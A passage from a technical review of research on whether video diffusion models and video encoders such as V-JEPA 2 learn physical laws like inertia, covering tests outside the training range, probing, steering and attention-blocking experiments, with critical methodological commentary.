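This result looks better than the one for uniform motion, but the collision test was easier in one respect. The training clips had shown each ball's speeds from the missing region, paired with different speeds of the other ball, so only the combinations were new. In the uniform-motion test, no training clip had shown the intermediate speeds.

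### A ball slower than any in training

Kang and colleagues next trained two models on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested them on speeds from 1 to 2.5. A ball that moves right at a speed of 1 covers 2.6 pixels in the three frames the models are given and should cover another 37 pixels in the remaining 29 frames. At 2.5, the slowest speed in training, it would cover 93 pixels in those 29 frames.

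The first model was trained only on balls moving right. When a ball started slowly, the model kept it moving right but made it too fast, shifting its speed towards the training range. For the second model, Kang and colleagues also flipped training clips horizontally, so the training data showed balls moving in both directions. This model sometimes generated a ball that reversed after the third frame and moved left.

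The reversals are stronger evidence than the wrong speeds that the models did not learn the law of inertia. Every ball in the flipped clips also keeps its velocity, as the law requires, so a model that applied the law would make the same prediction for a slow ball whether or not it had trained on those clips. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models generalise in a "case-based" way, by imitating the most similar training example.

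This explanation, taken literally, doesn't account for the reversals. Suppose the slow ball and a training ball of the same size are in the same place in the second of the three given frames. In the first and third frames, the two are 1.9 pixels apart if the training ball moves right at 2.5, and 4.5 pixels apart if it moves left at that speed. The ball moving right is always the closer match. A looser form of imitation fits better, in which the model samples one of several familiar continuations that roughly match the given frames.

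The failure could also come from the training data and the architecture, without any retrieval of individual clips. The rule "balls keep their speed" fits the training clips perfectly, but so does "balls keep their speed, which is always between 2.5 and 4". A diffusion model learns to generate clips like those in its training set, and nothing in that set favours the more general rule. The model's treatment of a slow ball then depends on how its architecture extends the patterns it has learned. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the output of an ordinary regression network flattens out beyond its training data. Such a network would also make slow balls too fast.

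But flattening doesn't explain the reversals either. With the flipped clips included, a speed of 1 lies between the training velocities of −2.5 and 2.5, and a smooth curve through both groups would give roughly the right answer. The second model's errors resemble those seen with the wide gap in speeds, where generated balls also drifted towards one group or the other.

Kang and colleagues flipped clips this way in all experiments unless they state otherwise, so reversals may also have contributed to the large errors for slow balls in the main tests.

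### Conflicts between colour, size, speed and shape

To test which kinds of similarity matter if the models rely on similar examples, Kang and colleagues built correlations into the training clips. In one set, every ball was red and every square was blue. They then started test clips with a blue ball or a red square, so that each object matched some training examples in colour and others in shape. In all 1,400 tests, the blue ball turned into a blue square, or the red square into a red ball, right after the given frames.

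They did the same for every pair of four attributes.

| Attributes in conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour stayed and shape changed |
| Size and shape | Size stayed and shape changed |
| Speed and shape | Speed stayed and shape changed |
| Colour and speed | Colour stayed and speed changed greatly |
| Colour and size | Colour stayed; size changed, in many cases only slightly |
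| Size and speed | Both mostly stayed, with a slight advantage for size at extreme values |

From this they infer that colour is the most likely to stay the same, followed by size, speed and shape. The evidence is strong that colour ranks first and shape last, but the order of size and speed rests on a small effect at the edges of the range. In a control experiment with only red balls, size and speed stayed accurate even at extreme values, so the conflict caused the changes. The order also held when they replaced the autoencoder with the one from CogVideo, a published video generator.

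Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how much each change alters the picture, since the training loss compares compressed versions of clips. If a square just encloses a ball, the two differ only at the corners, which make up 21% of the square, whereas a change of colour affects every pixel of the object. They tested this with red rings and blue balls. Turning a ring into a ball means filling its hole, a much larger change than adding corners. In this test the generator did not always preserve colour over shape, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring.

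The order therefore depends on the colours, shapes and sizes used in the experiment, so it can't be applied to natural video as a fixed ranking. It still suggests one reason why generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues used a second simulator, PHYRE, to test models on new combinations of objects. Its scenes contain balls, bars, jars and walls, which fall, collide and rotate. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other object types, which gives 70 possible combinations, or templates. They kept 10 templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. The models received only the first frame, in which nothing moves yet.

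Measuring velocities from pixels was unreliable because many objects looked similar, so ten people judged from their first impression whether each clip obeyed the laws of physics. The table shows the share of clips they judged abnormal.

| Weights | Training templates | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
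| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

More varied data and a larger model both helped considerably, unlike in the tests with unfamiliar speeds. Kang and colleagues conclude that training sets need more combinations, not just more clips. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because the number of clips rose from 600,000 to 6 million along with the number of templates. Separating them would require training on 6 million clips from only six templates.

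The judges' standard was also lower than the one in the speed tests, because a clip can look plausible and still differ from what the simulator calculated. Some of these differences aren't errors in the model's predictions, since a shift of less than a pixel can determine whether a ball passes through a gap or gets stuck.

Smaller experiments tested whether models could combine events that appeared only in separate training clips. One model was trained on clips of a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and of a red ball bouncing off a wall while a blue square stood still. It correctly generated both movements at once. Another was trained on separate clips of collisions and bounces, and correctly generated a collision followed by a bounce. But when the training clips with bounces contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision, an error that imitating those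 clips could produce.

### A network with motion built in

Li and colleagues repeated the out-of-range tests on the same simulator with a network designed to extrapolate. It first reduces each of the three given frames to the positions and sizes of a set of features. It subtracts successive positions to get velocities, and successive velocities to get an acceleration. For every new frame, it then calculates

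new acceleration = old acceleration + f

new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration

new position = old position + new velocity

where f is the output of a small learned network. If a ball is at 20, 21 and 22 in the given frames, its velocity is 1 and its acceleration is 0. With f = 0, the next positions are 23, 24 and 25. It doesn't matter whether the training clips included this speed, because the network measures it from the frames.

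Li and colleagues compared their network with the smallest type of diffusion model from the earlier study, on five kinds of motion. At 256 by 256 pixels, the diffusion model's average position error rose from 0.069 inside the training range to 0.369 outside it, while their network's rose only from 0.044 to 0.057. When they replaced the three equations with a direct prediction of the next state, the error rose from 0.104 to 0.273.

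Their network also avoided the conflicts between colour and shape. After training only on red balls moving right, it correctly predicted the path of a blue square moving left. It draws each new frame by shifting the pixels of the last input frame, so colour and shape carry over without having to be learned.

The result shows that, with a suitable architecture, clips of balls contain enough information for accurate predictions out of range. It doesn't show that a network can discover inertia from video, because constant velocity and constant acceleration are built into the equations. Collisions are a better test of what the network learned, since f has to supply the sudden change in velocity. The error after impact was 0.063 inside the range and 0.104 outside it, compared with 0.070 and 0.333 for the diffusion model.

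The size of the advantage is uncertain because Li and colleagues report single runs and trained the diffusion model for only 10,000 to 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the earlier study. The diffusion model's error rose 5 to 28 times as much as their network's, depending on image size and on whether one model learned all five kinds of motion. Longer training alone probably wouldn't eliminate the difference, since the fully trained models of Kang and colleagues also failed outside the training range.

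Later papers have used the same simulator for other purposes. *Render, Don't Decode* (Nzoyem and Comi, 2026) uses about 30,000 of its collisions to train a network that represents each frame as the weights of a small network that draws it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator's clips to probe large generators for physical quantities that may not show in their output.

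### Generators trained on natural video

Kang and colleagues ran one experiment to test whether their result extends to a pretrained generator. They trained Stable Video Diffusion, which had learned from internet video, for another 300,000 steps on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the range of training speeds and 0.908 outside it, both higher than the errors of their own model with 89.5 million weights. Pretraining on natural video therefore didn't produce a law of inertia that survived this training. However, the added training on a narrow range of speeds may have overwritten something the generator could do before, and they didn't test the original version.

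Nobody outside the companies that train the largest generators can say which speeds or combinations fall outside the training data. The training sets include objects moving at many speeds, so an everyday request may fall between cases seen in training, where even the ball models did well. But natural scenes vary in so many ways at once that no training set can cover every combination. Kang and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem in robotics, where objects, speeds, camera positions and tasks all vary.

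Realistic output doesn't show whether a video generator has learned a physical law. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says current models learn physical principles from massive video datasets, and cites a clip from Google's Veo 3 of a basketball bouncing down a staircase with realistic gravity. But the model could have produced that clip by imitating similar ones, since bouncing balls are common on film. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out another possible explanation, that an apple may fall in a generated clip simply because the prompt asked for it. The ball models in the main tests received no text, so this second explanation doesn't apply to them.

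Results on simulated scenes may also overstate how well a generator handles filmed ones. In the benchmark *Apple-$\pi$* (2026), current video models did worse on real-world cases than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. They also generally did worse when several laws applied in succession. *Apple-$\pi$* attributes the gap between real-world and simulated cases to models' trouble identifying and tracking objects in realistic pictures. Kang and colleagues deliberately removed this difficulty by using plain balls on an empty background.

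## A simulated rolling ball shown to networks trained on natural video

Kang and colleagues trained their generators on simulated balls, so their results show what a network can learn from such clips. To find out what a network has learned from natural video, researchers can keep its weights fixed and use rendered sequences only for testing.

Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, did this with still pictures. They showed rendered chairs, cars and other objects to networks trained on photographs, and split the variance of each layer's activations by its cause. They isolated the effect of viewpoint by averaging the activations over all chairs seen from one angle, and the effect of style by averaging over all angles of one chair. In the classifier AlexNet, the share due to viewpoint fell from 26% to 16% over the three layers they studied,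 while the share due to style rose from 28% to 49%. For 1,000 photographs of chairs, the most similar rendered view had the right orientation to within 20° in 60% of cases when they compared activations from the earliest of these layers, but in only 26% with the last. In a collection of real objects photographed from 41 angles, the share due to rotation also fell, but by less, from 35% to 30%.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to large video encoders. They wanted to know whether these networks contain anything like a physics engine, the part of a simulator that stores a short list of positions and velocities and uses it for every calculation. Cognitive scientists have long debated whether people judge physical events with such an engine or with separate rules of thumb.

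### Two encoders and two kinds of rendered clip

V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels gives 1,568 patches, 196 for each of eight time steps. Each patch has a list of activations, 1,024 numbers long in the smallest of the three versions tested. The layers update these lists through attention, which gives each patch a weighted average of information from the others. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict the activations for hidden patches, while VideoMAE-v2 learns to reconstruct their pixels, a task that rewards keeping visual detail.

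IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes, supplied clips of possible and impossible events. In the impossible clips, an object vanishes, appears from nowhere, changes shape, or breaks off its path. The clips come in pairs that match except for the violation, which happens at a single frame, so a network can't use texture or colour to tell which clip is impossible. The set with public labels has only 180 possible and 180 impossible clips.

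To know the ball's velocity exactly, Joseph and colleagues rendered their own clips with the simulator Kubric. A ball with a radius of 0.3 m rolls without friction over a plain floor, 8 m square, under a camera 10 m up. The 392 clips at constant velocity combine eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 m/s and seven starting positions. In another 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily at 2 to 10 m/s². Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second.

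### The rise at one third of the depth

Joseph and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all patches and trained a linear probe on these averages to tell possible from impossible clips. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, the probe was right about 50% of the time in the early layers, no better than guessing. About one third of the way through the encoder, its accuracy rose to between 85% and 95%. They named this region the Physics Emergence Zone. The rise came at the same depth for all three kinds of violation. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

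Joseph and colleagues report no untrained baseline. For this result, the early layers partly compensate for that gap because they score at chance, so a simple readout can't pick out the impossible clips before the network has processed them.

Accuracy peaked in the middle third of V-JEPA 2 and then declined towards the output. To check that this wasn't peculiar to the probes, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer's activations and used its prediction errors to spot impossible clips. The middle layers again gave the best results. The first layer also did well, probably because the predictor is a network too and can compute what the layer lacks.

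Independent tests support the rise more clearly than the decline. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed the same families of encoder at four depths. On IntPhys2, a newer rendered benchmark, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score above both impossible ones, so guessing gets one scene in six right. With a small nonlinear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% at a quarter of its depth and 54% at three quarters. The other test used pairs of nearly identical clips, 55% of them filmed. The share of pairs with both clips judged correctly rose from 52% at a quarter of the depth to 86% at the last layer, so there was no decline on this mostly filmed material. A linear probe got at most 48% of the pairs right, although one had been enough for IntPhys.

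A smaller network showed no clear rise in accuracy across its layers. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) probed VideoMAE-base, which has 12 layers, on IntPhys. Accuracy was 69.8% in the first layer and 70.1% in the best one, a difference well within the spread between test folds. The study used only 216 training clips, but its result agrees with the finding that the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models also lack a clear rise.

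Joseph and colleagues also ran the layerwise test on other tasks, to see whether everything becomes readable at this depth. Detecting whether a clip's frames had been shuffled showed the same rise, but counting objects, classifying photographs and classifying the filmed hand actions in Something-something did not. The researchers conclude that the zone supports tasks that depend on how a whole clip unfolds, and argue that single frames or brief cues can be enough for Something-something. That argument is hard to reconcile with the dataset's emphasis on what happens over time. The result on hand actions leaves open how far the pattern extends to filmed events.

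### Surprise without a trained probe

A trained probe learns from labelled examples what an impossible clip looks like to the network. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* describes a test without this step. The original V-JEPA receives the first frames of a clip, predicts the activations for the frames that follow, and then receives those frames. Its surprise at time t is

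Sₜ = Σ |predicted activation − actual activation|

summed over all the activations concerned. The clip with the higher average surprise counts as the impossible one. Unlike a probe's score, this measures something the network does with its activations.

The two tests give different results for VideoMAE-v2. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, its prediction error identified impossible clips only slightly better than that of untrained networks. Yet Joseph and colleagues could read plausibility from the activations of its largest version. One possible reason is that VideoMAE-v2 predicts pixels, and errors in texture may outweigh the error caused by a vanished object. The activations can therefore contain information about plausibility that has little effect on the prediction error.

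On the surprise test, the same version of V-JEPA did much better on some sets of clips than on others. For object permanence, the principle that objects don't appear or vanish, it was right 86% of the time on IntPhys, 71% on the rendered benchmark GRASP and 72% on the filmed benchmark InfLevel. Untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. Filming alone can't explain the drop from 86%, because GRASP is rendered, as IntPhys is.

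Of the three filmed properties, V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks only on permanence. The tests of the other two, gravity and solidity, require the viewer to first see another clip that shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time. But it also failed on collisions and solidity in GRASP, where no earlier clip is needed. A high score on IntPhys is therefore evidence that a network has learned that objects persist and keep their shape, but not much evidence that it has learned how they interact.

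### Speed early, direction later

IntPhys labels events as possible or impossible, but it doesn't show which quantities a network uses to judge them. For the rolling ball, Joseph and colleagues knew the exact velocity and described it both as horizontal and vertical components (v_x and v_y) and as speed and direction. They trained the direction probes to predict the sine and cosine of the angle because the angle itself jumps from the end of its scale back to the start after a full turn.

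Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone, where probes also read v_x and v_y more accurately. Joseph and colleagues compare this with the primate visual system, in which early areas respond to local motion and later areas combine these responses over a wider part of the visual field.

The order of frames may account for the difference. Playing a clip backwards reverses the ball's direction but doesn't change its speed. All the constant-velocity clips last equally long, so the length of the ball's path gives its speed, and a network can get that length from the patches the ball crosses, whatever their order. To tell a ball rolling left from one rolling right, it needs the order. This would fit with the result for shuffled frames, which became detectable at about the same depth. Rendered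 clips could easily test this explanation. One ball could roll quickly and stop halfway through the clip, while another covers the same path at half the speed. If the early layers encode only the length of the path, a probe on them shouldn't be able to distinguish the two starting speeds.

The lack of an untrained baseline matters more here, because speed can be read out from the start and every patch already spans two frames. Some of the early score for speed may therefore not come from training on natural video.

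Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the network can obtain acceleration without first computing velocity, since acceleration is readable just as early. Their clips can't show this, because every accelerating ball starts at rest. After a time t, the ball has a speed of at and has covered a distance of at²/2. In clips of equal length, the acceleration a, the average speed and the distance covered are therefore exactly proportional to one another. A probe for the size of the acceleration would reach an R² of 1 on a layer that encoded only average speed. Using balls with different starting speeds would remove this proportionality.

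As in the earlier example of a ball at constant speed, a single late frame partly reveals the ball's direction. At 7 m/s the ball travels 4.4 m from a starting point at most 2 m from the centre along either axis. If the ball stays in view, a linear probe given only its final position reaches an R² of 0.60 for the sine and cosine of its direction. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.97 in the zone, so position alone can't explain that result, but it might explain moderate scores in earlier layers.

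### What averaging over patches hides

If the picture shows exactly the floor, the ball is about as wide as one patch and fills roughly one of the 196 patches at any time step. Averaging over all patches therefore dilutes what that patch encodes. If a layer copies the ball's direction to the other patches, the average will reflect that direction much more strongly, even though the network as a whole has gained no information.

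Joseph and colleagues examined this by probing individual patches of V-JEPA 2 Large. Direction suddenly became readable from single patches between layers 7 and 8 of 24. From about there on, a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half. Scores for probes on the patch average rose more gradually and reached moderate levels in earlier layers. Joseph and colleagues infer that the early layers already carry information about direction, but in fragments tied to particular places. The sharp transition is therefore a change in where and in what form the network holds direction. A probe that combined the patches while keeping track of their positions might read direction at an earlier layer.

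### Units that respond to a direction

To see how the zone encodes direction, Joseph and colleagues fitted a curve to the response y of each unit:

y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

Here θ is the direction the ball rolls, and the fitted weights β₁ and β₂ give the direction to which a unit responds most strongly. In layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, most of the units examined had a clear preferred direction, and these directions formed a ring covering the full 360°. The preferred directions of neurons in a motion area of the primate brain form a similar ring. In the first layer of the network, direction preferences were sparse and disorganised.

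Joseph and colleagues take the ring as evidence against a physics engine, which would store v_x and v_y. But a ring would also appear if the network did store v_x and v_y and mixed them at random across its units. A unit that adds a times v_x to b times v_y responds with

a v_x + b v_y = r (a cos θ + b sin θ)

where r is the speed. For any given speed this is the same kind of curve, with its peak at an angle that depends on a and b. Random values of a and b spread the peaks around the circle. The two possibilities differ in how the response depends on speed, because in the mixture it grows in proportion to r. The ball clips contain seven speeds, so researchers could check whether the ring gets wider as the ball gets faster.

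The scores for v_x and for direction don't settle the question either. With these seven speeds, a linear probe would reach an R² of 0.80 for the sine and cosine of the direction on a layer that encoded only v_x and v_y, and the same R² for v_x on a layer that encoded only the sine and cosine.

### Counting the dimensions of direction

A physics engine can represent a velocity in the plane with only two numbers. To count how many V-JEPA 2 uses, Joseph and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe for direction and removed what it relied on, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. In the zone, they had to remove about 40 to 50 independent features before the probes for direction failed, and about 20 for plausibility. The count depends on the threshold for failure, and with a stricter one, most layers from the zone on had between 66 and 136 dimensions for direction.

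The number of successful probes can exceed the number of dimensions along which the parameter moves the activations. In the earlier example of two units that share a disturbance, changing the parameter moves only one unit, but the best probe relies on the difference between the two. If a researcher removes that difference, the sum of the units still varies with the parameter, so the procedure can find a second successful probe. Tens of successful probes show that the ball's direction is hard to erase from V-JEPA 2, but not that the model encodes it in tens of dimensions.

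Steering gave a similar result. Joseph and colleagues changed the activations in layer 8 to make balls rolling in any of the eight directions appear to roll at 90°. They measured the effect with a separate probe, trained on different clips from those used for the steering probes. Before the change, this probe's readings were off target by 83° on average. Moving the activations along the directions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50°. With 20 probes, which make up 40 dimensions, the error fell to 12°.

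In the abstract of the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Joseph and colleagues call this "orders of magnitude more" than steering takes in language models, where changing one direction in the activations is often enough. The comparison is loose because researchers usually judge language-model steering by the model's text, which may change even when a probe could still find traces of the old state elsewhere in the activations. The V-JEPA 2 experiment measured steering with a probe, which can pick up every trace the intervention misses. The experiment also doesn't show whether later layers would use the new direction.

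Alam steered plausibility in VideoMAE-base by adding a single direction and likewise measured the result with a probe in layer 5. The probe's output changed when he altered layers 0 to 5 but never when he altered later ones. He interprets this as a sign of where the network represents physics, but changes after layer 5 can't affect a probe that reads layer 5.

### Blocking attention to nearby patches

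In the Physics Emergence Zone, some parts of the attention mechanism concentrate on patches that are close together in space and time. To test whether this matters, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches only in these layers and ran the probes again. As a control, they tested how well the altered network classified photographs from ImageNet.

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Plausibility | ImageNet |
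|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 3 patches apart | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Up to 1 time step apart | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 3 time steps apart | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Blocking both kinds of nearby attention almost eliminated the network's performance on direction but barely affected its performance on photographs. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because an intervention that simply damaged the network should have lowered all the scores. Either kind of attention alone was enough for direction, so the network seems to have two ways to determine it.

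Joseph and colleagues conclude that plausibility and direction share the same mechanism. The table only partly supports this, because both tasks need nearby information but depend on it in different ways. Blocking attention up to three time steps apart reduced performance on plausibility to chance but left direction at 0.83. Blocking the two short ranges together reduced performance on direction far more than on plausibility.

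The longer block is also hardly local. With eight time steps, it cuts 44 of the 64 possible pairs of time steps, so patches in the middle of the clip can take in information from only one end. A photograph is a weak control here because nothing in it changes over time. A better control would be a task that requires several frames but no motion, such as detecting that a resting ball has changed colour.

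### Is there a physics engine inside?

A physics engine would store a velocity once and use it for several purposes. So Joseph and colleagues compared the directions in activation space used by the motion probes and the plausibility probes. In most layers from the zone on, the average angle between the two groups was 69° to 75° for the ball's direction of motion and 80° to 83° for its speed, where 90° would mean no overlap.

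In a space of 1,024 dimensions, almost any two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular. Alam found an angle of 85° between the plausibility direction and a random one. Joseph and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect by chance. A random group of 66 to 136 dimensions captures 6% to 13% of any other direction, and the group for the ball's motion captured 7% to 13% of the plausibility group. The overlap was no greater than chance, and they say that this rules out a shared variable.

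But a program that did use velocity to judge plausibility could give the same result. It could store the ball's velocity before and after each frame and use the size of the change as its measure of surprise. A sudden change would be equally surprising whether the ball was rolling left or right, so surprise would not correlate with direction. Probes for velocity and surprise would find separate parts of the program's memory, even though the program computes surprise from velocity. In some IntPhys clips, velocity is irrelevant, since a cube that turns into a cone is impossible however it moves.

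A removal test like that of Elazar and colleagues would address the question better. If deleting the direction dimensions from layer 8 made later layers worse at detecting broken paths but no worse at detecting changes of shape, the network would probably be using direction to detect broken paths.

The experiments make it unlikely that V-JEPA 2 contains a physics engine with a few separate variables that a researcher could find with one probe and change by moving along one direction. They provide much weaker evidence about whether it calculates with velocities in a form that is harder to isolate. The first point may be enough for designing steering methods, but the second matters more to the debate in cognitive science, which concerns the calculations behind a judgement.

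### From one ball to several objects

The findings about speed, direction, the ring and the number of dimensions come from one ball on an empty floor. The rise in plausibility comes from the IntPhys scenes, which contain several objects and screens that hide them.

The use of only one ball matters most for the claim that V-JEPA 2 has no separate store for each object. Joseph and colleagues base this claim on the finding that patches all over the picture carry the ball's direction after the transition. Spreading the direction everywhere causes no confusion when only one object is moving, but when two objects move in different directions, the network has to track which direction belongs to which object. Clips of one ball can't show how it does this.

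CLEVRER, a benchmark of simulated collisions between cubes, cylinders and spheres, provided a partial check on the depth at which direction becomes easier to read. Joseph and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for the motion of each of 48 kinds of object. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, the scores rose at about the same depth as for the single ball. But they remained below about 0.35 for every kind of object, compared with 0.97 for the ball, so the probes did not capture most of the variance in each object's motion.

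Averaging over patches may be part of the problem, because it mixes the signals of all the objects. If so, probes on the patches around each object should do much better. If they don't, the encoders may represent direction accurately only when a single object is in view. CLEVRER is also rendered, so it extends the test to busier scenes but not to natural video. Joseph and colleagues warn that their ball clips may not reflect how the encoders represent physical structure in natural video, and that diffusion models, which they did not test, may represent it differently.

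## Simulated motion, collision and gravity inside video diffusion models

In October 2026, Kneifl and colleagues extended this kind of test from encoders to three video diffusion models, to find out whether the models represent physical quantities such as speed and gravity or only reproduce familiar patterns of motion. Some of their clips contain two or five balls moving in different directions, which can also help show how a network distinguishes the motions of several objects.

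### Three scenes with known physics

Every clip has 81 frames and lasts 3.4 seconds. In the rolling scenario, a ball with a radius of 6 to 12 cm crosses a wooden floor in any direction at a constant speed of 3 to 12 cm per second, filmed from directly above. In the collision scenario, two balls moving at 4 to 12 cm per second meet and rebound without losing energy. In the projectile scenario, a ball starts in mid-air and flies along a parabola, and the strength of gravity differs from clip to clip.

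The simulator, Genesis, calculated only the rolling motion. Objects barely rebound when they collide in Genesis, so the researchers used exact formulas for the paths of the colliding and flying balls. They also gave all balls the same density, because otherwise a heavy ball and a light one could look identical, and no probe could recover momentum from the video. But equal density also means that a high score for mass shows only that a network represents size.

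Gravity ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², about 40 to 70 times weaker than on Earth, so that the ball stayed in the air for the whole clip. Under Earth's gravity, a dropped ball would fall 56 m in that time. The scenario therefore tests whether a network registers how sharply a path curves, at accelerations unusual for an object of this size, but not whether it has learned how strong gravity is on Earth.

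### One denoising step per clip

The three models are Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). All have public weights and generate a clip from a first frame and a text prompt. An autoencoder compresses the clip's 81 frames into 21 time steps, and the model divides the result into small patches called tokens. In Wan 2.1, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a clip has about 33,000 tokens.

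Kneifl and colleagues added noise to each compressed clip and recorded the activations of the model's transformer blocks during one denoising step. They used six noise levels, ranging from one where the clip is about six times as strong as the noise to one where it is about a hundredth as strong. The model received the first frame without noise, as these models do when they generate video.

A probe with separate weights for every token would have far too many weights to fit on 200 clips, so the researchers averaged the activations over many tokens before fitting a ridge probe. The whole-clip readout averages over all tokens. The object readout averages only over the 1–2% of tokens inside a disk that follows the ball and has 1.5 times its radius. For quantities that change during a clip, such as the speed of a flying ball, the researchers averaged within each time step and fitted one probe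 to all the steps.

The researchers split the folds by video and ran the shuffled-label check as described earlier, with 50 shuffles per probe. The input baseline applied the same averaging and the same kind of probe to the noisy compressed clip together with the clean first frame.

### Scores for the activations and the input

The table shows R² for the object readout, averaged over ten blocks, with clip and noise equally strong. The input baseline is in brackets.

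| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Rolling direction, x component | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Radius of the rolling ball | 0.99 (0.31) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.95 (0.58) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
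| Approach angle in a collision | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

Speed and direction are fairly easy to read from the noisy input, so the transformer blocks improve their scores only modestly. Even that improvement may come from denoising alone, because removing noise makes any quantity contained in the clean compressed clip easier to read. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that results for such quantities can't distinguish good denoising from a representation of physics. Gravity and launch angle are better tests because their scores on the noisy input are low.

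However, the input can contain information even when its score is low. A ball's size is visible in any frame, yet the input baseline for radius is only 0.31 in Wan 2.1. This is because the object readout averages over a disk that grows with the ball, which removes most traces of size. With the whole-clip average, the baseline rises to 0.94. The large improvement for radius in the table therefore can't mean that the transformer worked out the ball's size. Ghorbani objects more generally that such baselines are too weak to show what a model adds.

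Some of the reported gains are also inflated because the baseline scores below zero. For one component of a flying ball's direction, the object readout in Wan 2.1 scores 0.49, a gain of 1.58 over the input probe, which therefore scored −1.09. Guessing the mean would score 0, so the gain over that guess is 0.49.

### Information at the ball's own tokens

For most measures of motion, the object readout did better than the whole-clip readout, especially for gravity. The whole-clip scores for gravity were 0.13 in Wan 2.1, 0.23 in CogVideoX-1.5 and 0.17 in Open-Sora 2.0, compared with 0.92, 0.90 and 0.61 for the object readout at the ball. The whole-clip scores for rolling speed were higher, between 0.64 and 0.78.

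This comparison alone doesn't prove that the rest of the picture lacks the information, because averaging over 33,000 tokens could also dilute it. For the scenarios with a single ball, Kneifl and colleagues therefore placed two decoy disks of the same size on the opposite side of the picture. One stayed at the mirror image of the ball's starting position, and the other moved along the mirror image of the ball's path. The researchers found that tokens far from the ball carry little of the relevant information.

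The moving decoy also tests whether the object readout merely picks up the disk's position. A transformer's activations usually depend on where a token is in the picture, so an average over a moving disk might reveal the disk's path even if the network ignored the ball. A disk on the mirrored path would then work equally well. Since the decoys scored poorly, the object readout must rely mainly on something present where the ball is.

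In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, patches all over the picture encoded the ball's direction from the middle layers on. This may be because a generator has to output each part of the picture in its place, while V-JEPA 2 outputs no picture. But the studies also used different clips and probes, so attributing the difference to the networks' tasks would require a direct comparison.

Keeping information at each object lets a model represent several motions in one scene. In the collision clips, probes on the tokens of a single ball recovered its changing speed with an R² of 0.95 in both Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX-1.5, and its direction about equally well. Both models therefore encode at least two motions at once without mixing them up, although nobody trained them to separate objects.

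Total momentum is an exception to the advantage of the object readout. It scored higher with the whole-clip average in all three models, for example 0.90 instead of 0.76 in CogVideoX-1.5. The object readout may have done worse because it gave a large ball and a small one equal weight, although momentum depends on mass as well as velocity. The researchers averaged the activations within each disk and then averaged the two results. In the whole-clip average, the larger ball counts for more because it covers more tokens.

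### Gravity in a single time step

The quantities in these scenes depend on several frames, but the transformer may combine information from those frames in a single time step. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues fitted probes to one frame of pixels, one time step of the compressed clip (with and without noise), and one time step of activations. Probes on the pixels scored at chance, but the clean compressed clip already contained some information about speed.

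Predicting gravity from the clean compressed clip gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12. Each of the clip's time steps merges four frames covering a sixth of a second, during which the path hardly curves. Predicting it from a single time step of activations gave 0.41 to 0.81, so the transformer must have brought information from other time steps to the tokens at the ball. This is better evidence of computation by the network than the score for speed, which the compression partly explains.

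The ball's height in a late frame could account for part of the score, because stronger gravity pulls the ball lower and the starting height, launch speed and gravity vary independently across clips. With the ranges used, a probe given only the ball's height would reach an R² for gravity of 0.20 halfway through the clip and 0.52 in the last frame. A chance-level score from pixels doesn't rule this out if the pixel probe also averaged over the disk, because that average discards the ball's position. Height alone could explain the scores near 0.41, but not those near 0.81.

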